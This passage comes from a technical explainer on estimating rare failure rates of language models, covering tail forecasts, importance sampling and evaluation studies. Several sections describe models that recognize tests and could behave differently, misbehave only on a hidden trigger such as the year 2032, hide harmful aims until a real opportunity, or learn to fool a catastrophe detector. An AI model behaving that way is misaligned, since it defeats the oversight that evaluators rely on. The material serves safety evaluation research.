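A second assistant could be identical except that it handles the unusual request properly. If the evaluation misses that request, each assistant's 1,000 scores are a random sample from the same Gaussian. Any statistic calculated from these scores, including the kurtosis, the fitted σ and b, the tail index and a goodness-of-fit result, therefore has the same distribution for both assistants.

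Choosing a heavier curve doesn't solve the problem, because it raises the forecast equally for an assistant with no hidden failures. With a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, a Gaussian predicts 0.0001 outputs above 80 in 100,000 trials, a Gaussian-Laplace curve with equal shares predicts 0.8, and a Laplace curve predicts 10. The true averages are 3 for the assistant with the hidden mode and 0.0001 for the other, so the Laplace forecast is high enough to cover the hidden failures but far too high for the assistant without them.

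Seeing 1,000 ordinary scores is hardly evidence against a hidden mode. An evaluator who thought the two assistants equally likely beforehand should still put the chance of a hidden mode at 49%. By the rule of three, the frequency of unseen failures could be as high as 0.3%, a hundred times the real figure. Having a 95% chance of seeing the mode at least once takes about 100,000 trials. Seeing ten examples on average, enough to fill the ten scores that determine the line, takes about 333,000. With only a few examples in the sample, the forecast would depend heavily on how many there happened to be.

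Schwarzer and Niekum reach the same conclusion about fitting more scores and using a generalized Pareto distribution. Both can reduce other errors, but neither adds information about a population missing from the sample. An evaluator could compare past forecasts with the results of past deployments and raise every new forecast by the average shortfall. That would allow for hidden modes in general, but it couldn't identify which model has one.

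### Forecast errors on real conversations

Schwarzer and Niekum used WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT, to see which errors occur in practice. They calculated several scores for each conversation, some with the small model Qwen3-0.6B. They repeatedly forecast the highest of 50,000 scores from a sample of 5,000. The next table gives the average errors in units of the tail's local scale, which is b for an exponential tail.

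| Score | Average forecast error |
|---|---|
| Toxicity of the reply | +2.46 |
| Length of the reply | +1.85 |
| Improbability of the reply, per token | +0.83 |
| Chance that Qwen3-0.6B's reply starts with an offensive word | +0.35 |
| Improbability of the whole reply | −0.66 |

The rank term alone would give +0.79 in every row. Only the per-token improbability is close to that value, and the rest differ too much for a single correction to work for all of them.

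Schwarzer and Niekum attribute the large positive errors to upper limits on the scores, such as the maximum of 1 for a toxicity score. The line is fitted to lower scores and continues straight past the limit, while the worst score in deployment lies close to it. They found a similar error in the same test on a uniform distribution, which has a hard upper limit. But their estimates of the curvature term changed a lot with the amount of smoothing, so they could not cleanly separate its effect from that of a limit.

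There was no clear sign of a hidden failure mode in the four scores with positive errors. This is only weak evidence against one, because the test mainly detects modes with frequencies between about one in 50,000 and one in 5,000. Rarer modes would usually be missing from the simulated deployment too.

### Training a model to have predictable failures

The curvature term and the occupancy gap depend on the model, so a developer can try to reduce them by changing the model. Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tuned models to minimize the squared difference between the line's forecasts and the worst scores in a simulated deployment.

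In the password game, the researchers gave Qwen3-0.6B a one-word password and told it never to reveal it. The score was based on the probability that the model's next token was the password. For each password, the researchers used a program to write 1,864 moderately difficult prompts and added six much stronger ones, which an automated search had optimized to extract that password. A simulated evaluation used 44 prompts and a deployment used 891, so the evaluation usually contained none of the strong prompts, while the deployment contained about three. The researchers trained on 33 passwords, tested on seven others, and repeated the experiment ten times.

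The other experiment used a small neural network that moves through an 8-by-8 grid towards a goal. About 0.15% of the layouts are full of traps. An evaluation of 96 layouts usually contains none of these, and a deployment of 1,920 contains about three. The score is regret, the difference between the best possible return and the return the network achieves. The researchers ran this experiment 30 times.

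They compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning, which reduces the risk directly on the same tasks, and with a simple correction that rescales the forecasts without changing the model. The table shows the factor by which each method reduced the squared forecast error for the worst case.

| Method | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Correction only | under 20 | 6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | under 20 | 15 |
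| Ordinary fine-tuning and correction | under 20 | 26 |
| Forecast fine-tuning | about 60 | 14 |
| Forecast fine-tuning and correction | about 75 | 52 |

Forecast fine-tuning clearly outperformed ordinary fine-tuning in the password game, but it did no better in the gridworld until the researchers added the correction.

Fine-tuning also made the models safer. In the password game, forecast and ordinary fine-tuning both cut the probability of a leak on the worst prompt by about 40 orders of magnitude, but forecast fine-tuning changed the model's normal behaviour less than a hundredth as much. In the gridworld, the worst regret fell to 29% of its original value with forecast fine-tuning and to 38% with ordinary fine-tuning.

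Making a model's failures predictable does not by itself make the model safer. Schwarzer and Niekum found that their basic objective often made models predictable by making them worse, so in the main experiments they blocked any update that would raise a task's risk. In a simpler password game without this restriction, the line predicted a 35% chance of a leak on the worst prompt before training, when the actual chance was 93%. After training, the prediction was 97.8% and the actual chance 98.3%, so the forecast had become accurate but the model was even more likely to leak the password.

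It is also unclear how well the method works on larger models. In three runs with Qwen3-8B, it reduced the squared error by a factor of only about 1.4. The typical error in the forecast probability fell from a factor of about 12 to about 9.

A more basic limitation is that the training data contained the rare failures. The test passwords were new to the model, but the researchers made the strong prompts the same way for training and testing. The experiments therefore show that developers can make a known failure mode fit the rest of the tail, but not that this would help with a mode nobody has found, which is the case that makes forecasts dangerous.

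### When deployment differs from the evaluation

In the hidden-mode example, a large enough evaluation would find the failure, because evaluation and deployment trials came from the same distribution. If the distributions differ, even an unlimited number of trials can give the wrong answer.

Forecasts from a smooth tail most often miss severe failures because what users ask has changed. For instance, Wang's forecasts from easy questions were mostly too low for hard ones. Williams and colleagues measured the effect on real traffic. They took conversations from an earlier ChatGPT deployment, had the unreleased GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the rates in actual use.

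The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate later observed was 35.2, a difference far too large to be sampling error. To find the cause, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment. Changes in the conversations explained errors of at most about a factor of 2.5. The largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the live product.

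Older data made the forecasts somewhat worse. Forecasts based on WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent traffic. These results cover successive chat models from one company and misbehaviours common enough to be counted. Williams and colleagues caution that the results provide little evidence about a model with substantially new abilities or tools.

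Attackers can change the distribution much more. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that inputs that are very rare in normal use can become common when someone deliberately looks for them. Suppose an attacker finds and publishes the unusual request from the hidden-mode example, and 1% of all messages then contain it. Failures rise from 3 to 1,000 per 100,000 messages, although the model hasn't changed. An evaluator who had measured the original rate perfectly would underestimate the new one by a factor of more than 300. To prepare for this, the evaluator needs to know how hard the request is to find as well as how often ordinary users send it.

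A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use because it recognizes the test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own behaviour came from evaluations. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from six groups of traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of those from real use and 5.1% of those from their simulated deployment. Recognizing a test makes it possible for a model to change its behaviour, but does not mean that it will. In 27% of runs in one group of tests for scheming, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of conversations in real use.

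Realistic test conversations remove many of these clues, but not all. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If no test input suggests that date, the failure probability in the evaluation is exactly zero, so no number of trials would find the failure. Replaying past conversations won't help either, because they all took place before 2032.

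### Could rough estimates expose deliberate misbehaviour?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Hilton works, argues that even very rough estimates of tail probabilities could reveal a model that hides harmful aims. A catastrophic action usually takes many coordinated steps, so a model without such aims would almost never produce one by accident. A model with them would try to behave well during tests but occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity to act on them. Its rate of catastrophic outputs in testing would be tiny, but far higher than the accidental rate.

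Suppose the deceptive model makes this mistake once in a billion test inputs, while an honest model produces a catastrophe by accident once in 10²⁰. Estimates wrong by a factor of 10,000 in either direction would still distinguish the two models, since the deceptive model's estimate would be at least 10⁻¹³ and the honest model's at most 10⁻¹⁶. Random sampling would take billions of trials to find even one of the deceptive model's mistakes. ARC therefore wants to estimate the probability by analysing the network's internal structure, without needing to find an input that causes the failure.

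The argument depends on the system that decides which outputs count as catastrophic. If this detector wrongly flags one harmless output in a million, the deceptive model's flag rate is 1.001 per million and the honest model's is 1.000, too close for a rough estimate to distinguish. Missed catastrophes matter less if the misses are random. Even if the detector catches only one catastrophe in 1,000, the deceptive model's rate of detected catastrophes is 10⁻¹², far above the accidental rate. But a capable model might learn which catastrophes the detector can't recognize and produce only those. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that a model smarter than its detector could fool it.

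The model must also have some chance of making a mistake on the test inputs. Hilton's model would have no such chance if it needed reliable evidence that the year was 2032 and no test input contained that evidence. Its measured rate of catastrophe would then be no higher than an honest model's.

Even with a perfect detector, the estimate could be wrong by much more than a factor of 10,000. *Competing with sampling* describes a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. An evaluator could estimate each probability from a few million samples and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸, instead of needing 10¹⁸ samples. But if the conditions are not independent and one cue triggers all three, the true probability is one in a million, and the calculation is too low by a factor of a trillion. Deliberate misbehaviour is likely to have this structure,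 because a model that waits for an opportunity might check several signs that all depend on whether the opportunity is real. To avoid the error, the method would have to detect that dependence inside the network.

Current methods are still far from this. Wu and Hilton estimated how often transformers with one to four layers would output particular tokens whose true probabilities were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Methods that search for inputs producing the token generally beat methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal values and extend its tail, though both beat random sampling. This is discouraging for ARC's plan, because a deceptive model's mistakes may be too hard to find by searching.

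Extending the distribution of internal values also brings back the problem of tail shape. The more elaborate of the two methods that Wu and Hilton tested splits each internal state into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that this is correct if the parts are jointly Gaussian, but that otherwise they may be dependent, which can bias the estimate.

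The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has had more success with simpler networks. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a method that uses about as much computation as N random samples and sometimes estimates probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. But those networks had random weights. A trained network that has learned to hide its aims would have a much more complicated structure, and ARC is still working on extending the method to trained networks.

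ARC's formal goal is also too weak to guarantee that a method could expose deception. The goal is a squared error no larger than that of random sampling with the same computing time, which for n samples is about p/n when the probability p is small. A method that always outputs zero has a squared error of p², which is smaller than p/n whenever p is below 1/n. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* gives the example of estimating the chance that a random combination opens a lock, where an estimate of zero is almost exactly right but completely uninformative. With a million samples, an estimate of zero would meet the error target for both the deceptive model and the honest one. The target doesn't require an error that is small relative to p, which a method would need to separate the two models. ARC also requires the estimate to follow from the network's structure, and expects such methods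 to do far better than the target on trained networks.

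## How can rare failures be measured with fewer trials?

Distinguishing a failure rate of one in a million from one in a billion requires an estimation error that is small relative to the rate, and plain sampling needs a very large number of trials to achieve that. For a Gaussian-Laplace distribution with equal shares, estimating the chance of a score above six standard deviations to within 10% takes 12 million trials, nearly all of which pass. Importance sampling draws trials from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and then reweights them to estimate the failure rate under the original distribution.

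### The estimator and its variance

Call the original density f and the density that supplies the trials, known as the proposal, q. Each failure x counts as

w(x) = f(x)/q(x)

instead of 1. If the proposal makes an output 1,000 times as likely, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights over all failures, divided by the number of trials n.

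The average contribution of one trial is the integral of (f/q) × q over the failures. This equals the integral of f, which is the true rate p. The estimate is therefore unbiased if q is positive wherever a failure can occur. Its variance is

(1/n) × [∫ f(x)²/q(x) dx − p²],

where the integral again covers only the failures. Setting q equal to f gives p(1 − p)/n, the variance of plain sampling. The best proposal is f/p on the failures and zero elsewhere. Every weight is then exactly p, so the variance is zero. Nobody can use this proposal without already knowing p, but a good one should resemble it, producing mostly failures and in the same proportions as the original distribution.

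Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance along these lines. If r is the share of proposal draws that fail, then

variance / p² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r],

where D is the chi-square divergence, a measure of how far the proposal's mix of failures differs from the original mix. The first term shrinks as failures become more common. The second grows when the proposal favours some failures over others.

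### Tilting a Gaussian-Laplace distribution

A standard way to build a proposal is exponential tilting, which multiplies the density by exp(θx) and rescales it:

q(x) = exp(θx) f(x) / M(θ).

Here M(θ) is the average of exp(θx) under f. For Reed's general version of the Gaussian-Laplace distribution, with decay rates α above the centre and β below it,

M(θ) = exp(μθ + σ²θ²/2) × αβ / [(α − θ)(β + θ)].

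The corresponding function for the tilted distribution is M(s + θ)/M(θ), which works out to

exp((μ + θσ²)s + σ²s²/2) × (α − θ)(β + θ) / [(α − θ − s)(β + θ + s)].

This is the original formula with α − θ in place of α, β + θ in place of β, and the mean of the Gaussian part shifted by θσ². The tilted distribution is therefore also Gaussian-Laplace and is as easy to sample as the original. The tilt θ must stay below α, because M(θ) is infinite at or above α. A power-law tail can't be tilted upward, because M(θ) is infinite for every positive θ.

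With σ² = b = 0.5 as before, α and β are both 2. Setting θ to 1.8 lowers the upper decay rate from 2 to 0.2, raises the lower one from 2 to 3.8, and moves the mean of the Gaussian part from 0 to 0.9. About 35% of draws then exceed 6, compared with 0.00084% before. Each draw above 6 has weight 11.8 exp(−1.8x), where x is its score, so a score of exactly 6 counts as 0.00024 of a failure and higher scores count for less.

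Beyond 6 the original density is almost exactly exp(1 − 2x), which makes p equal to exp(−11)/2. The integral in the variance formula is then

M(θ) exp(−11 − 6θ) / (2 + θ).

Dividing the second moment by p² and subtracting 1 gives a relative variance of 14.2 per trial, so a relative standard error of 10% takes 14.2/0.01, or about 1,420 trials. Plain sampling needs about 8,400 times as many.

| Proposal | Draws above 6 | Trials for a 10% standard error |
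|---|---|---|
| Original distribution | 0.00084% | 12 million |
| Tilted, θ = 1 | 0.39% | 34,000 |
| Tilted, θ = 1.8 | 35% | 1,420 |
| Tilted, θ = 1.95 | 77% | 2,500 |
| Original distribution moved to centre 6 | 50% | 160 |
| Gaussian centred at 6 | 50% | infinite variance |

Increasing the tilt from 1.8 to 1.95 more than doubles the share of failures but makes the estimate less precise. The first term of the variance falls from 1.9 to 0.3, but the second rises from 12.3 to 25.0 because the draws spread far beyond the scores where most real failures lie. Moving the whole distribution to 6 works better than tilting here, since the moved distribution soon falls at the same rate as the original.

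### Why a Gaussian proposal has infinite variance

Tilting a Gaussian only moves its centre. An evaluator who believed that the scores were Gaussian with variance 1 would therefore choose a Gaussian centred at 6 with the same variance. Half its draws exceed 6, but the integrand in the variance formula is now

f(x)²/q(x) = √(2π) exp(2 − 4x + (x − 6)²/2).

For large x, the squared term outgrows 4x, so the integrand increases without limit and the variance is infinite. A Gaussian proposal has this problem whatever its mean and standard deviation, because its tail is lighter than the target's exponential tail. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, warns that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but "can also give infinite variance".

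How much this matters in practice depends on the proposal's width. With a standard deviation of 1, the integrand does not return to its height at 6 until a score of 14, and a draw that high has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, so this Gaussian would do about as well as the moved Gaussian-Laplace distribution. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the highest of 1,000 draws would typically be about 6.8, and a fifth of real failures score higher than that. A typical estimate would be almost 20% too low, yet the standard error estimated from the sample's weights would be only about 6%.

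Even the wider Gaussian fails if the evaluator reuses its draws for a threshold of 10, because a thousand draws have only a 3% chance of including any score that high. A thousand draws from the distribution tilted by 1.8 would include about 155 scores above 10, enough to estimate a probability of one in 357 million with an 18% standard error. The tail's shape affects the precision of plain sampling only through p, but in importance sampling it also determines whether a proposal works.

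The calculation also requires the correct f in the weights. If the evaluator used the Gaussian density there as well, the estimate would settle at one in a billion, and more draws wouldn't correct it. The company in the running example doesn't know the density of its severity scores, so it can't estimate their tail this way.

### Reweighting a language model's outputs

Evaluators can avoid this problem by reweighting outputs instead of scores. A language model assigns a probability to every token it produces, so anyone with access to those probabilities can calculate how likely the original model and an altered one were to produce a given output. The ratio of these two likelihoods is the output's weight, and calculating it requires no assumption about the severity tail.

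*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) applies exponential tilting to TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. One of the scores was a readability index, on which a high value means the text is too difficult for children. Stories could not be drawn directly from the tilted distribution, so the researchers used a Markov chain. At each step, the program cuts the current story at some point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that makes stories appear, over time, as often as they would under the tilted distribution.

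This method measured probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could with roughly the same number of generated tokens. The score distributions were "strongly non-Gaussian", with extreme values more common than in a Gaussian. Some of the far-tail estimates changed by nearly 100% when the researchers doubled the chain length, so they are reliable only to an order of magnitude. When Yang and colleagues later tried the method on events with known probabilities below about one in 100,000, it never reached them.

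Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often safety-trained models produce harmful outputs. Their repeated sampling had shown that many of these outputs appear only after thousands of tries. They therefore sampled from an altered version of the tested model that produces harmful outputs more often, and weighted each harmful output by the ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to it.

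Across 313 StrongREJECT queries and five models, estimates from 1,000 draws per query from the proposal distribution generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 draws per query from the original model. Importance sampling matched the larger sample with 10 to 20 times fewer draws, and about 500 draws were enough for probabilities around one in 10,000. In a second test, on flattery and invented facts, the advantage was greater for flattery, which was rarer.

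The 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to check the smallest estimates. Ten failures in 10,000 give a Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.05% to 0.18%, and the comparison left out queries with no failures. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of failure was 5 × 10⁻¹², which no feasible amount of ordinary sampling could confirm. One of 25 harmless-looking rewordings of the same request had an estimated probability of 0.0015. The researchers sampled from the original models on the rewordings with the highest estimates, and the results agreed with those estimates.

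Rewording a query affects the estimate so much that an estimate for one query is a poor guide to a model's behaviour in use. The researchers therefore combined the estimates for many rewordings to make forecasts for unseen queries.

The method needs access to the model's internals, so outside testers can't apply it to most commercial models. The judge's mistakes also affect the method's estimates, and it measures the rate of false positives as efficiently as the rate of real failures.

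### Searching for the inputs that cause errors

Kim and colleagues changed the distribution of inputs instead. They took nine arithmetic word problems from the GSM8K benchmark and turned the names and numbers into parameters, which gave about 100,000 variants of each problem. In each trial, a model answered one variant several times, and the trial counted as a failure if the majority answer was wrong. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

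The failures clustered around particular values. In a problem about a juggler's coloured balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In another problem, 81% of Gemini's failures involved an area of 35.

The researchers used the cross-entropy method to find such values automatically. It starts by drawing every parameter value with equal probability. After each batch, it keeps the variants that failed, weights them to correct for the current proposal, and makes the values they contain more likely in the next batch. After ten rounds, the evaluator mixes the result with some of the original distribution and uses the mixture as the proposal.

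The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini on one problem with 16 answers per variant. On the same problem, the saving was a factor of 2.75 with eight answers and 1.06 with four. Majority voting removes accidental mistakes and leaves the variants that a model consistently gets wrong, which are easier to target. Most of the other savings were below a factor of ten. The method saves little when errors are spread evenly, and it saved almost nothing on one problem with a failure rate of 2.6%.

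Plain random sampling is also a weak baseline here. To match the precision reported for the largest saving, a standard error of 0.32% of the rate, it would need at least 29 million trials. The problem has only about 100,000 variants, so an evaluator could run every variant many times with fewer trials than that. The method is more valuable when there are too many inputs to test them all.

The measurements separated models that an ordinary benchmark could not. On one problem with 16 answers per variant, the estimated failure rates were 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen. On a test of 1,000 variants, each model would average less than one error. But these rates assume that every variant is equally common. If users asked about 2/7 more often than other fractions, the rate for gpt-oss-20b on the juggling problem would be higher.

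### Earlier comparisons on small transformers

Wu and Hilton (2024) tested two importance samplers that estimate how often a random input makes a model choose a rare target token. They measured the true probabilities by running the model on about 4.3 billion inputs for each of eight kinds of random text.

Both samplers favour inputs that raise the target token's score. One adjusts each position in the input separately, and it did better on the smaller models. The other, which reweights the distribution of whole inputs and samples from it with a Markov chain, did better on the larger models, where combinations of tokens matter more. A simpler method fitted a Gaussian to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, then estimated the probability from its tail. It was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

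Wu and Hilton's scoring made the importance samplers look more dependable than they were. A sampler that finds no suitable input returns zero, for which the scoring rule is undefined, so the researchers first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* points out that a real evaluator would not have those probabilities. Without the adjustment, both samplers often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

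That study proposes multilevel splitting. The method works in stages, like the measurement of response lengths by Eshra and colleagues, but it simulates the model's internal states instead of generating prompts. Each stage keeps the states closest to producing the target token, then copies and slightly alters them, until some states produce it. Multiplying the fractions kept at each stage gives the probability of the target token.

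The simulation needs an assumed distribution for the internal states, so its estimates depend on the tail shape of that distribution. In tuning, the median error score was about five times as high with a Gaussian as with a heavier-tailed Student's t distribution. Splitting generally did better than the earlier methods when the scoring treated overestimates and underestimates alike. When the scoring penalized underestimates more, Wu and Hilton's method of recombining internal states often did better than splitting, because it tends to overestimate.

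*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) suggests that the Alignment Research Center's later methods, which use no samples, could eventually help train models on losses dominated by rare events.

### Kinds of failure that the proposal misses

Suppose a model fails in two ways, each with a probability of five in a million. The proposal makes the first kind of failure 10,000 times as common but leaves the second unchanged. In 1,000 draws, the evaluator expects 50 failures of the first kind, each with a weight of 1/10,000, and has a 0.5% chance of seeing the second kind. Nearly every evaluation will therefore give an estimate of about five in a million, half the true rate, with an apparent standard error of 14%. When a failure of the second kind does appear, it has a weight of 1 and raises the estimate to about 100 times the true rate. The average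 over all evaluations is still correct because these rare overestimates offset the usual underestimates.

The observed weights don't reveal the problem, because all the failures in a typical sample have the same weight. Yang and colleagues make the same point about the diagnostics they use while training a proposal. Their method trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for differing too much from the original. They tested it on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could measure independently, mostly whether a given token appears in a short text. For token events rarer than one in ten million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. Individual estimates were still rough. For a typical event that rare, 95% of estimates from 128 GPT-2 Small draws were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

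In another test, the weights made the estimates look far more precise than they were. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a small story-writing model would continue a given opening with toxic text, which happens about once in 80,000 attempts (*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). They ran the method of Angell and colleagues 40 times with 14,336 samples each. About 45% of the samples were toxic, and the weights suggested that they were as informative as 750 independent failures, which would imply an error of about 4%. But the estimates from the 40 runs had a standard deviation three times the true probability. Plain sampling with the same budget would have had a standard deviation of 2.4 times the true probability, so the method found many more failures but measured their rate less precisely.

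This test used one opening and one small model, and the event was much rarer than those in the original checks. Liu and colleagues propose an alternative that uses only the original model. It generates many outputs in parallel, pausing at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in a failure. It then copies outputs in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, but a poor grouping wastes samples. On the same opening, the best version was about twice as efficient as plain sampling, while a version that grouped outputs only by their toxicity so far was less than half as efficient.

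A proposal can also become unsuitable when evaluators change what counts as a failure. For another opening, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after collecting the samples, which raised the true failure rate from 44 to 289 per million. Reusing samples from proposals built for the stricter definition gave estimates about 60% too low, because those proposals had rarely produced the milder failures. The best versions of Liu and colleagues' own method gave estimates within 2% of the true rate.

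As a common safeguard, Kim and colleagues take a fixed share λ of the draws from the original distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/λ, so the variance is at most about 1/λ times that of plain sampling. With a share of 10%, even the narrow Gaussian proposal would give an estimate with finite variance. In the example with two kinds of failure, though, the safeguard doesn't help find the second kind, because the proposal already produces it at its original rate.

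### Finding a failure is not measuring its rate

Red-teamers search for inputs or outputs that show a failure, and one success proves that the failure is possible. To estimate its rate, an evaluator also needs to know the probability of each result under both the search and the original distribution. Wu and Hilton note that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if someone can compute the ratio of these two probabilities. A person who rewrites a prompt until it works usually can't say how likely they were to arrive at that wording.

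The probability of a known harmful output is a lower limit on the failure rate, but it is usually too low to be useful. If a model gives each token of a 100-token reply a probability of one half, the whole reply has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The model could word the same harmful content in many other ways, and the failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all these versions.

A failure rate can also be estimated when no example can feasibly be found. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code designed to be infeasible to reverse. Importance sampling would return zero for any chosen code, because it could not feasibly find an input that produces it. But the codes behave like random numbers, so the probability of any particular one is easy to estimate, at about one in 2²⁵⁶.
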